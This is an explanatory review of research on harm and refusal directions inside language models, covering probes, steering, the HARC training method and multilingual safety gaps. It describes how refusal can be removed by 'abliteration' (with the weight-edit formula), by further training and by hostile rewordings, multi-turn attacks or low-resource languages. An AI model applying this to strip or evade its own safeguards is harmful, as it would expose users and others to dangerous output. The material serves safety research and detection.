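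Zhao and colleagues then trained models further to accept harmful instructions. This reversed the models' refusals but had minimal impact on where their activations placed harmful requests, and the detector kept working. This counts in favour of robustness under one change of training. It is also further evidence that harm and refusal are separate, since training changed one and mostly left the other alone. (A harm signal also remains in models from which people have deliberately removed refusal.)

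This training was a fairly weak test of the harm signal, though. A model can learn to comply by changing only what it does after it classifies a request, with little need to change the classification itself. A harder test would reward the model directly for making harmful requests look harmless to the detector.

### What refusal responds to

Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions varied more across categories of harm than refusal directions did. This would make sense if models learn to recognise many different dangers but refuse in much the same way each time. The finding counts against a single harm direction and raises the question of whether different kinds of harm share a mechanism.

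Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, such as not knowing the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares the two kinds of refusal on matched requests and finds that they share a dominant direction. Since a question that a model can't answer need not be harmful, the shared direction is better described as refusal than as harm. What the researchers extracted from safety refusals carried over to knowledge-based refusals more readily than the reverse, so each kind probably has some structure of its own.

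Refusal also now appears to involve more than one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues identified several refusal directions that work independently. Maskey, Dras and Naseem found in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) that one global direction captures refusals of harmful requests across tasks, while wrongful refusals of harmless requests vary with the task and take up more dimensions. This may be why removing the global direction works poorly as a fix for models that refuse too much.

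Reblitz-Richardson traced where refusal comes from in Ai2's OLMo-3-7B, which has released snapshots from throughout its training. A direction fitted on the base model to separate requests that the finished model would refuse from those it would accept had a cosine of only 0.155 with the finished model's refusal direction. Directions fitted on separate halves of the data agreed almost perfectly, so noise alone does not explain the low cosine, and most of the refusal mechanism must have formed after pretraining. By contrast, three directions that separate moral from neutral text had reached a cosine of 0.999 with their final pretrained form by the end of pretraining. Instruction training then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later stages hardly moved them.

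Reblitz-Richardson also tested which information the refusal mechanism uses. The experiment paired matched requests that lead to opposite moral judgments, copied part of the activation from one into the other, and measured how much of the effect of copying the whole activation this reproduced. In OLMo, copying 16 directions of moral content reproduced 66% of the effect on the model's moral judgment but only 24% of the effect on refusal. Copying a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. Refusal in OLMo therefore seems to depend on a fairly narrow harm signal rather than on most of the moral content that the model uses elsewhere. However, the sample was only 42 pairs, and a confidence interval for the difference between judgment and refusal included zero.

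In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, copying moral content reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment, while a harm direction alone reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal. Removing the refusal direction from Llama also reduced its accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to 60%, whereas removing random directions made almost no difference. In OLMo, removing the refusal direction stopped refusals completely but lowered accuracy only from 75% to 73%. Both models contain a harm signal but connect it to refusal differently, so evidence that networks converge on a concept of harm does not show that they also converge on how to respond to it.

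### Wording that weakens one signal or both

A low refusal rate on harmful requests doesn't show whether a model failed to detect the harm or detected it and failed to refuse. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that the model needs more or better safety data if its harm signal is damaged, but a repair to the way it uses that signal if the signal is intact.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found both failures. They fitted harmfulness and refusal directions on 300 AdvBench requests and 300 everyday ones, then measured where prompts that had drawn harmful answers fell along each direction. With some forms of hostile wording, the harm signal stayed high and the refusal signal dropped, much as Zhao and colleagues had described. With others, the harm signal dropped instead. One form lowered both, so before the model began its answer, the prompt looked much like a harmless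 one.

This limits the claim that models detect harm even when they comply. The claim is true for some wordings, and Zhao and colleagues made it only for some. Where wording lowered only the harm signal, the signal along the refusal direction was active but the model still complied, so that signal can't be sufficient for refusal.

Chua and colleagues also tracked the signals while the model wrote its answers. They fitted new directions on the first 32 tokens of answers, comparing harmful answers with harmless ones and refusals with harmful answers. For prompts that had lowered only one of the signals, both came back strongly once the model started answering. For prompts that had lowered both, the signals rose to a moderate level, between those for harmless and openly harmful answers. They conclude that the model recognises what it is producing, but too late to change its answer.

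The readings show that information about harm is available again by then, but the probe may only be picking up vocabulary from the part of the harmful answer already written, which is present however the original request was disguised. A direction fitted on harmful and harmless answers could easily be tracking their topic rather than harm. Chua and colleagues also took each group's reading at the token where its signal peaked, which probably makes the recovery look stronger than an average over the answer would.

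How separate the two directions are depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, their cosine similarity was highest around layer 12 of 32 and fell in the late layers, where one signal could be active without the other. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) likewise reports that the signals are entangled in early layers and separate in deeper ones. It also reports that shifting the recognition signal changes a model's understanding of a request without triggering refusal. Zhao and colleagues, however, produced refusals by steering along the harmfulness direction. The results may differ because of the layer or the steering strength used.

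If the two signals can come apart, training might hold them together. That is the idea behind HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling. For a harmful request, let p_harm be the cosine between the activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the cosine between the activation at the end of the prompt and the refusal direction. The training penalty is

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

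The penalty disappears only when both signals exceed a margin m. For harmless requests, a similar penalty discourages positive values of either signal. The method applies the same penalties to the opening of the answer. The formula raises each signal separately, and the two become linked because the same examples raise both.

HARC cut the average success rate of four types of hostile prompt from 43% to 9% in the Llama model and from 63% to 13% in a Qwen model. It also reduced wrongful refusals on the XSTest prompts, from 11% to 4% and from 9% to 3%. Ordinary refusal training on the same data lowered the success rates to 16% and 26% but raised wrongful refusals to 24% and 34%. HARC also penalises the model for drifting from its original answers to harmless requests, and some of its advantage may come from that. Ordinary refusal training had no such penalty, so the comparison doesn't isolate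 the effect of coupling.

The method helped least with prompts that had lowered both signals. Their success rate fell only from 35% to 29% in Llama and from 42% to 34% in Qwen, though it fell much further in a 70-billion-parameter Llama, from 69% to 24%. Chua and colleagues explain that the training can amplify a harm signal but can't create one, and these prompts produced very little signal to amplify. Further training on a fairly small number of harmful examples undoes the link.

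### Harm signals in long conversations

A harmful aim may be spread over several messages, none of which looks harmful by itself. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) studied conversations of up to ten turns with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They generated hostile conversations with three automated methods and fitted harmfulness directions at the last token of the user's message, measuring AUROC early, midway and late in each conversation.

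Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to separate as they went on, especially in the middle and late layers. Removing the earlier turns, or packing them all into one message, generally weakened this harm signal, so it depends on accumulated context, as a concept of someone's aim should. The harm signal was also more consistent across layers and models than the refusal-related signal, and only weakly aligned with it.

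Husieva and Alvarez conclude that such conversations don't succeed by suppressing the harm signal. Their evidence is correlational, and they note that later messages may state the harmful aim more openly. That would also improve the results of a detector that only picked up explicit wording.

The refusal-related direction is a proxy for refusal, because it comes from the difference between hostile conversations that succeeded and ones that failed. Both groups are hostile, so they are probably harder to tell apart than harmful and harmless conversations, which could explain some of the difference in steadiness.

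The test data are another problem. Husieva and Alvarez sensibly fitted their directions on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests matched on topic. But the harmful requests in the test set include a threat to an ex-partner, while one of the harmless ones asks for the location of the Hollywood Walk of Fame, so a topic detector could do well on it. One item labelled harmful asks whether drinking bleach cleanses the body and how much would be safe, which expresses no harmful aim.

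Directions fitted on one type of conversation worked best on that type and moderately well on the others. The cosine similarities between these directions were low to moderate. Harm may span several dimensions, and each type of conversation may give a different direction within them. Each direction may also reflect the style of the conversations it was fitted on. Either way, a single direction fitted on short requests may be unreliable on long exchanges.

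### Does steerability mean fragility?

Adding one vector can make a model classify a cake as dangerous, but this doesn't show that the model's concept of harm is flimsy. Any quantity that a system uses can be manipulated in this way. If you hold a match to a thermostat's sensor, the heating switches off even though the room is cold. This shows that the thermostat uses the sensor, but not whether the sensor measures ordinary room temperatures accurately.

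Chua and colleagues found that rewording a harmful request can lower a model's harm signal while the request stays harmful. This is better evidence that the signal is fragile than the fact that it can be steered, because fragility depends on how the signal responds to inputs the model could receive. Steering bypasses the input and sets a value directly inside the network, possibly one that no text would produce. It would be more worrying if steering the signal had no effect on the model's behavior, because the model might not be using the signal.

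The strength of the push matters for the same reason. In the earlier two-dimensional example, adding 5w moved a harmless request to where harmful ones naturally lie. Adding 50w would move it far beyond any real request, so the model's response would be little evidence of how it normally uses the direction. A push that is too weak can also mislead. Reblitz-Richardson attributes an earlier failure to flip replies to the size of the push.

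Venkatesh and Kurapath's point that different directions can have the same effect also applies to refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes eleven categories of refusal and non-compliance, each with its own direction. Steering along any of them had similar effects on how much the model refused, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. A random direction of equal strength is a useful control, and it undermined the reply-inversion result in Llama. Copying activations between real requests avoids some of these problems because the model produces the copied values by itself.

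A model may use information about harm even when an intervention on that information has no clear effect. When Reblitz-Richardson copied harmful content into Llama's activations at layer 16, the refusal signal rose. Removing harmful content at that layer had no clear effect, but removing it at earlier layers lowered the signal. Llama's refusal was apparently determined before layer 16, so an experiment that intervened only there would have missed the point at which harm affected the decision.

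## One harm direction fitted in twelve models

Most of the experiments above used models that had already learned to refuse, so they provide little evidence about where the harm signal comes from. Llorente-Saguer compared four families of small models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 3. Each family included a base model, an instruction-tuned model and an "abliterated" model, which is a tuned model with its refusal direction removed. The base models should lack the harm signal if safety training creates it, and the abliterated models should lack it if it is part of the refusal mechanism.

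To abliterate a model, a person takes its refusal direction r, scaled to length one, and edits every weight matrix W that writes into the activations:

$$W' = W - r\,r^{\top}W$$

After this edit, the matrices' outputs have no component along r. Volunteers had already published edited versions of all four models, and Llorente-Saguer used them unchanged.

Llorente-Saguer fitted a separate direction in each of the twelve models, using the same method. Activations have different numbers of dimensions in different model families, so comparing directions across families would require a mapping between their activation spaces, which the study doesn't construct. The study can therefore show that the same kind of information is readable in every family, but not that one family's encoding of it can be translated into another's.

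### Fitting and testing the direction

Llorente-Saguer reduced each prompt to one activation per layer by max-pooling, which takes the largest value of each coordinate over all the tokens. Llorente-Saguer then fitted the direction on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, and used another 50 of each to choose the layer. The test set had 670 harmful requests and 750 harmless ones. It included prompts from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two other collections of harmful requests, and the safe prompts in XSTest, none of which were used in the fitting.

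Llorente-Saguer used the difference between the two means as a direction, and also adjusted it in small steps to increase

$$U(w) = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\sigma\big(w\cdot(x_i - x_j)\big)$$

Here xᵢ is a harmful example, xⱼ is a harmless one, and n₊ and n₋ are both 100, so the sum covers 10,000 pairs. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 when the harmful example scores well above the harmless one. U is therefore a smooth approximation of AUROC. The adjusted directions were on average only 9 degrees from the mean differences. Average AUROC rose slightly, from 0.975 to 0.982, but the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate rose from 70.6% to 79.7%.

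The adjusted directions gave these AUROCs and detection rates:

| Family | Base | Tuned | Refusal removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) | 0.987, 84% | 0.988, 83% | 0.981, 72% |
| Qwen3.5 (0.8 billion) | 0.987, 84% | 0.979, 79% | 0.974, 75% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 0.980, 82% | 0.988, 86% | 0.991, 89% |
| Gemma 3 (1 billion) | 0.970, 71% | 0.981, 77% | 0.980, 74% |

The detection rates are noisy. One percent of 750 harmless prompts is seven or eight prompts, so a few unusual ones can move the threshold a lot. For the Qwen2.5 model without refusal, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 46% to 84%.

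The averages also slightly overstate the method's performance, because 370 of the 670 harmful test requests come from AdvBench, the source of the fitting data. With Alpaca as the harmless set, the direction detected 87% of AdvBench requests, 60% of HarmBench requests and 65% of JailbreakBench requests. All three datasets contain fairly blunt requests, so HarmBench and JailbreakBench are not very different from the fitting data.

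Still, the direction captures something that cruder measures miss. Random directions, with the sign flipped whenever that helped, reached AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.74 but never caught more than 8% of harmful requests. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text, caught less than 2%. Two dedicated safety classifiers did better than the probe. Llama Guard 3 caught 93% of the harmful requests, and WildGuard, which has 7 billion parameters, caught 99.6%. ShieldGemma did much worse, catching 30%.

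### What the base models already contain

The base models scored about as well as the tuned ones, so safety training is not necessary for the signal. Removing refusal through abliteration also made little difference. Llorente-Saguer reports a change in AUROC of no more than 0.003, though the paper's detailed results show drops of 0.007 in Qwen2.5 and 0.005 in Qwen3.5. This test is somewhat easier to pass than it sounds, because abliteration removes only what lies along the refusal direction, and the max-pooled harm direction lies far from it.

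Scores could be high in both a base model and its tuned successor even if tuning had erased the old signal and built a new one. To check this, Llorente-Saguer applied the base model's mean-difference direction, unchanged, to the tuned model and compared it with a direction fitted on the tuned model.

| Family | Angle between the two directions | AUROC, tuned model's own direction | AUROC, base model's direction | Detection, own | Detection, base |
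|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.975 | 0.973 | 64.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.987 | 0.988 | 82.1% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.2 | 39° | 0.988 | 0.978 | 82.7% | 75.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 73° | 0.979 | 0.922 | 75.1% | 17.5% |

In three families, most of what the probe detects in the tuned model was already present after pretraining, along roughly the same direction. Larger Qwen3.5 models, up to 9 billion parameters, gave similar results, with angles of 16 to 18 degrees.

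*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a similar test on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and two sets of models derived from them. One set was instruction-tuned, and the other was distilled, which here means trained on 800,000 samples curated with a stronger reasoning model. The direction between safe and unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC of the base model's probe on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027.

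Geometry explains why such a turn reduces the separation so little. If the harmful and harmless activations form two round clouds whose centres are a distance d apart, the separation is d along the line joining the centres and d cos θ along a line turned by an angle θ. At 30 degrees, that is still 87% of d. On the distilled models, Tsatsos's probes kept 88 to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82 to 86% predicted from the angles, perhaps because part of the turn was in dimensions along which the prompts hardly vary.

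The turn also has little to do with safety. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from irrelevant labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation turned most of them by similar amounts.

Pretraining could let a probe separate harmful requests from harmless ones without giving the model a concept of harm, since any model of English text learns which words go with crime. Tsatsos's data are better for checking this than Llorente-Saguer's, because XSTest pairs each type of safe prompt with unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words, as in killing a Python process and killing a person. Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt left out of its training. Probes on the base models reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, while the best classifier using only the text reached 0.728. So base models represent something about these requests beyond the words in them, although the scores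 are well below the near-perfect ones in the twelve-model study.

However, base models may have seen some safety data. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that Qwen base models refuse a substantial share of harmful requests, which suggests that their pretraining text included refusals or similar material. Two of Llorente-Saguer's four model families and three of Tsatsos's four base models are Qwen. The Llama results are therefore cleaner evidence that models can learn a harm direction from ordinary text alone.

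Refusal seems to carry over less well. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that post-training changes the refusal direction, and that a base model's refusal direction has only a limited effect when used to steer the tuned version. The comparison with harm is imperfect, because a direction can be good enough to detect a concept but not to steer the model. Still, the result is consistent with the harm signal forming first and later training adding most of the refusal mechanism.

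### The Gemma exception

Gemma 3 did not follow this pattern. Its harm direction turned by 73 degrees between the base and the tuned model. The base model's direction detected only 17.5% of harmful requests in the tuned model, compared with 75.1% for a direction fitted to the tuned model itself. The tuned model's direction also transferred poorly to the base model, where it detected 17.9%. Transfer worked well between the tuned model and the version without refusal.

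Someone who reused the base model's probe after tuning and checked only its AUROC of 0.922 might think it was still usable, even though it missed more than four in five harmful requests at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

Yet 0.922 is also higher than the angle suggests. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, then AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where d′ is the distance between the means in units of that width and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The tuned model's own AUROC of 0.979 corresponds to d′ = 2.88. A turn of 73 degrees should reduce d′ to 29% of that, or 0.84, which gives an AUROC of about 0.72. The measured 0.922 corresponds to a d′ of 2.01, or 70% of the original, so on these prompts the two Gemma directions have more in common than the angle between them implies.

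The Gemma exception is evidence against the assumption that tuning leaves information about harm in the same direction. It is still consistent with the claim that pretraining supplies this information, because each Gemma model has a good direction of its own. Nobody knows why Gemma differs. The difference could be peculiar to one small model, since Llorente-Saguer extended only the Qwen3.5 family to larger sizes.

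### Two directions from the same activations

Two ways of pooling activations gave directions separated by a wide angle, and this result most complicates the idea of a single harm direction. Llorente-Saguer gave the four tuned models requests in their usual chat format and pooled the activations of one layer both by max-pooling over the tokens and by keeping only the activation at the last token of the prompt. The resulting directions were 63 to 78 degrees apart, with a mean of about 73. (The match with the Gemma figure is a coincidence.) Each direction had an average AUROC of 0.99 on its own kind of activation, and the averages were 0.98 and 0.94 when each was applied to the other kind.

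An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose every request has three tokens and every activation has two numbers. The first number rises at a dangerous word. The second is large at the opening token of every request and rises again at the last token if the whole request was harmful.

| Typical request | First token | Middle token | Last token | Max-pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (0, 12) | (10, 2) | (3, 10) | (10, 12) |
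| Harmless | (0, 12) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 12) |

Max-pooling gives the difference (10, 12) − (0, 12) = (10, 0), which points entirely along the first number. The second number cancels because its largest value is 12 in both requests. Reading the last token gives (3, 10) − (0, 0) = (3, 10), which points mostly along the second number. The cosine between the two differences is 3/√109, or 0.29, so the angle is 73 degrees.

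Both directions separate the two requests perfectly, and each also separates them using the other's activations. The max-pooled activations score 14.4 and 11.5 along the last-token direction, scaled to length one. Removing the component along the last-token direction eliminates the last-token difference but leaves the max-pooled difference with 96% of its length.

Llorente-Saguer ran this deletion on the real models. With max-pooling over the same chat-formatted prompts, the difference kept 89 to 98% of its length, and the AUROC of a refitted direction changed by at most 0.02. At the last token, that AUROC fell by 0.19 to 0.40.

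Llorente-Saguer concludes from such drops that the harm signal is concentrated along a single direction for each way of pooling. The drops are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the test itself partly produces them. Deleting the difference between the two groups' means makes the means of the fitting examples coincide along every direction in any network, so a new linear probe can only use differences in how the two groups are distributed around their means.

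The two directions may also track different things. Researchers use the last-token recipe to find the refusal direction, and in these data harm and refusal mostly occur together. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) separates the two using requests that one model refuses and another answers. A score that depends only on the request can't distinguish the model that refused from the one that answered, so it gets 0 on the paper's statistic. The probability that the model's reply opens with a refusal gets about 0.45. Across 13 tuned models, a detector read at the end of the request got 0.04, and the same detector read at the last token of the prompt got 0.23. So the last-token direction probably tracks the model's upcoming decision as well as the request. Mishra and colleagues did not pool over tokens, so their results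 don't show what the max-pooled direction tracks.

The results also depend on the scoring method and on how tokens are pooled. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5, projecting activations onto a fitted direction gave AUROCs below 0.80, while scoring the same activations by their angle to a fitted direction kept AUROCs above 0.95. A researcher who tried only projection would have concluded that those layers mostly lacked the information. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) tried to predict harmful answers from a model's written reasoning and got an average AUROC of 0.925 with max-pooling but 0.720 from the last token alone.

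The phrase "Llama's harm direction" is therefore incomplete without the method used to read the activations. Two laboratories that pooled activations differently could get directions further apart within one tuned Llama model than the base and tuned Llama directions are from each other. The angle between two vectors is thus poor evidence about whether two networks share a concept, because a large angle may come from the method and a small one may only reflect the use of the same method on related models. Either direction may also differ from the one the model itself uses, since Llorente-Saguer measured only detection and did no steering.

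### Shortcuts in the prompts

Before Llorente-Saguer removed the full stops at the end of the AdvBench prompts, a classifier that used only the final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99, as good as the fitted direction later achieved on the same two sources. The HarmBench and JailbreakBench prompts never had final punctuation, so a full-stop detector would have flagged none of them and can't explain the results on those prompts.

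An earlier paper, *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), may have this problem. Llorente-Saguer fitted the method to 200 harmless prompts and no harmful ones. It found the main direction of variation among those prompts and flagged any prompt whose last-token activation made an unusual angle with that direction. In six Qwen models, it separated AdvBench from Alpaca with AUROCs of 0.937 to 0.964, and AdvBench from XSTest perfectly. The description of the method does not mention removing punctuation, so the last token of most AdvBench prompts was presumably the full stop.

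The angles of the harmful prompts also varied about five to nine times less than those of the harmless ones, which Llorente-Saguer suspected was due to AdvBench's uniform sentence pattern. In the twelve-model study, which removed punctuation and pooled over tokens, a closely related method that also used only harmless examples scored only 0.51 to 0.77. More than the punctuation had changed, so the full stops may not account for the whole drop.

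Question marks could be another shortcut. The fitted direction separated harmful requests from the safe XSTest prompts more easily than from Alpaca prompts, even though the XSTest prompts sound dangerous and should be harder to distinguish. Many XSTest prompts are questions, whereas AdvBench and Alpaca prompts are mostly instructions, so a direction that partly detects instructions would produce this result. Llorente-Saguer's cleaning rule covers question marks, but the paper lists 0% of XSTest prompts as changed, which is hard to reconcile with prompts such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

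Vocabulary is the largest remaining worry. The twelve-model study has no baseline that sees only the words. Schwarz, who adapted its recipe, supplied one. The two text-only classifiers described earlier separated AdvBench requests from XSTest with AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987. Llorente-Saguer's directions averaged 0.998 on that comparison, so a reader of activations had little room to show that it had learned more than vocabulary. (Such probes also lose much of their accuracy on less familiar prompts.)

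The study also covers a narrow range of conditions. Its main models have at most 1.3 billion parameters, and its prompts are single, cleanly written, undisguised requests in English. Model size is the least troubling of these limits, because Tsatsos and Schwarz each studied larger models.

The title of the twelve-model study refers to harmful intent, but the study's labels mark harmful requests, whatever the writer wanted. The data rarely separate a harmful aim from a dangerous topic or a harmful outcome. A study of intent would need to vary the aim while holding the topic and outcome fixed. For instance, it could pair the person who wants a spotless bathroom with one who asks about the same cleaning products to fill a room with gas.

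## The same harmful requests in 23 languages

The twelve-model study used only English requests. Translating a request changes nearly every word but keeps its topic, its likely outcome and the aim it expresses. If a direction fitted on English requests also works on Thai ones, it can't depend on English vocabulary alone.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, used Google Translate to translate harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. In each language, they compared the mean activations of 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts at the tokens after the request. Of the directions separating the two sets, they kept the one whose removal reduced refusal most. Removing the English direction made every model they tested far more compliant in the other languages. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction worked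 about as well, raising compliance towards or above 90% in every language where the models had refused reliably.

Yoruba was the exception, because the models seldom refused in Yoruba to begin with. Wang and colleagues think the fault lies before the refusal step. The refusal directions are roughly parallel across languages, but harmful and harmless prompts lie closer together outside English, so the model struggles to tell which kind it has received. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is near 1 for tight groups that are far apart and near 0 for overlapping ones. Their figures for Llama-3.1-8B don't fit the explanation well:

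| Language | Silhouette score | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.496 | 1.9% |
| Yoruba | 0.317 | 82.9% |
| Thai | 0.241 | 10.0% |
| Chinese | 0.227 | 11.9% |
| German | 0.218 | 3.5% |

If poor separation caused compliance, Yoruba should have been the second-safest of these languages. Qwen's results don't fit this explanation either, since Yoruba was better separated than German but Qwen answered harmful requests in Yoruba far more often. The silhouette score counts distance in every dimension, including ones that may not affect refusal, so poor separation in the dimensions that do affect refusal could still cause compliance.

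Refusal directions also transfer better from English to low-resource languages than the reverse. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tests Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Adding the English direction cut compliance with harmful requests from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. But removing the Bashkir direction left compliance in English at 6%, about where it started. Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't work reliably in any language. That seems too strong for Tajik, whose direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%. Still, one would expect weak directions from both languages, because the model rarely refuses in them and so provides little refusal to extract a direction from.

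### Missing the harm or failing to refuse

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested the explanation directly. They extended the translated prompts to 23 languages and sorted these by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Ten languages have more than 1% of it, and six have less than 0.1%: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The models refused these shares of the harmful requests:

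| Model | 10 well-resourced languages | 7 in between | 6 poorly resourced languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

Aziz and colleagues tested whether the models had missed the harm or had recognised it and failed to refuse. They pooled prompts from the ten well-resourced languages, fitted one direction separating harmful from harmless prompts, and scored prompts in the other languages along it. AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance even in the worst ones, including many where the model usually complied with harmful requests. They call this a harmfulness direction, but they read it at the last token of the prompt and chose the layer where removing it most reduced refusal. Given the evidence on separating harmfulness from refusal,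 the direction probably contains some of both.

The paper's title overstates its result. An AUROC of 0.85 shows that some information about harm is present, but the scores of harmful and harmless requests still overlap a lot. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC catches about 19% of harmful requests at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 83% at an AUROC of 0.99. Recognition of harm could therefore be much worse in these languages without being absent.

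### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

Harmful prompts in poorly resourced languages also scored lower along the direction. An invented example shows why this matters:

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Khmer | 3, 3.5, 4.5, 6 | 0, 1, 1.5, 2 |

In both English and Khmer, every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUROC is 1 in each language. A threshold of 5 classifies all the English requests correctly but detects only one of the four harmful Khmer requests. If a researcher has one harmful and one harmless labelled example in Khmer, with scores of 3.5 and 1, and sets the threshold halfway between them at 2.25, all eight Khmer requests are classified correctly. If the two examples instead score 6 and 2, the threshold is 4 and two harmful requests are missed.

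On the real data, one or two local examples per class often improved classification noticeably. Keeping the pooled direction and moving only the threshold usually beat fitting a new direction to the same few examples. That makes sense, since moving the threshold means fitting one number instead of the thousands in a direction.

This repairs the researchers' detector. The model's own refusal mechanism need not work the same way, but some evidence suggests that it does. When Aziz and colleagues added increasing amounts of the direction to Qwen's activations, refusal in poorly resourced languages recovered, but reaching its peak took a larger amount than in well-resourced languages. This is roughly the pattern expected if refusal began at a fixed level and harmful prompts in poorly resourced languages started further below it.

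They then built a switch. A small classifier, using ten directions from the well-resourced languages, judges each prompt. If it says "harmful", the method adds the pooled direction to the model's activations, and otherwise it removes that direction. The table gives the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, in percentage points, averaged over the six poorly resourced languages:

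| Model | Unmodified | Switch without local examples | Switch with 32 local examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Qwen | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Llama | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Without local examples, Llama did worse with the switch than without it. Llama's scores also seem to shift differently from one language to the next. In Gemma, a classifier given examples from one poorly resourced language did almost as well on the others, with an average F1 score of 0.912 on that language and 0.908 on the rest. (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.) In Llama, the averages were 0.804 and 0.628. The claim that models keep their concept of harm across languages therefore holds better for Gemma than for Llama.

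Even with local examples, some harmful prompts still went unrefused, and the reasons also differed between the models. In Gemma, the classifier had missed the harm in 94% of the unrefused prompts. In Qwen, the classifier had flagged 68% of them, but adding the direction still didn't produce a refusal. The extreme case was Qwen in Amharic, where the classifier flagged 84% of harmful prompts, but 52% of all harmful prompts were flagged and still not refused.

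Some of those Amharic answers may not have complied with the requests. The grading instructions counted garbled or irrelevant text as a failure to refuse, and a model that writes poor Amharic may be unable to write a clear refusal.

A small model may also fail to understand the request. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), models could open a web page that helps with a harmful request before answering it. When four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters opened the page, they gave harmful answers to an average of 64.3% of English requests and 52.7% of requests in lower-resource languages. The difference came mainly from requests the models failed to understand, so it was not a gain in safety. A small model might achieve a decent AUROC by recognising a single alarming word, without working out what the person wants.

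### Harmless requests with alarming wording

The harmless prompts in these experiments are translated Alpaca tasks, so a detector of dangerous topics would transfer too. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained English probes on two kinds of data. One set paired AdvBench with Alpaca. The other came from XSTest and used benign requests worded like harmful ones. The AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B were:

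| Language | Harmless prompts from Alpaca | Harmless prompts worded like harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Aya-Expanse-8B, a model built for multilingual use, showed a very similar pattern. To check whether bad translation was the cause, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how much of the original text survived. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored almost equally on this measure, but Telugu's AUROC fell by 0.208 between the two conditions, compared with 0.039 for Arabic and 0.019 for Vietnamese. Tokenisation is harder to rule out. Qwen splits Telugu into about eight tokens for each English word, and once the analysis accounts for such splitting, a language's resource level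 no longer significantly predicts the loss. Nine languages are too few to separate the effect of tokenisation from that of resource level.

The high scores also need some discounting, because Balani and Panda trained each probe on all the English prompts and tested it on translations of those same prompts. The probe may score 0.993 in French mainly because Qwen gives a French sentence nearly the same activation as its English original, which was in the probe's labeled training data. When Tsatsos tested probes on base models with types of XSTest prompt left out of the probes' training, none scored above 0.931, even in English. The collapse in Amharic may likewise reflect a general failure to represent Amharic sentences and have little to do with harm in particular.

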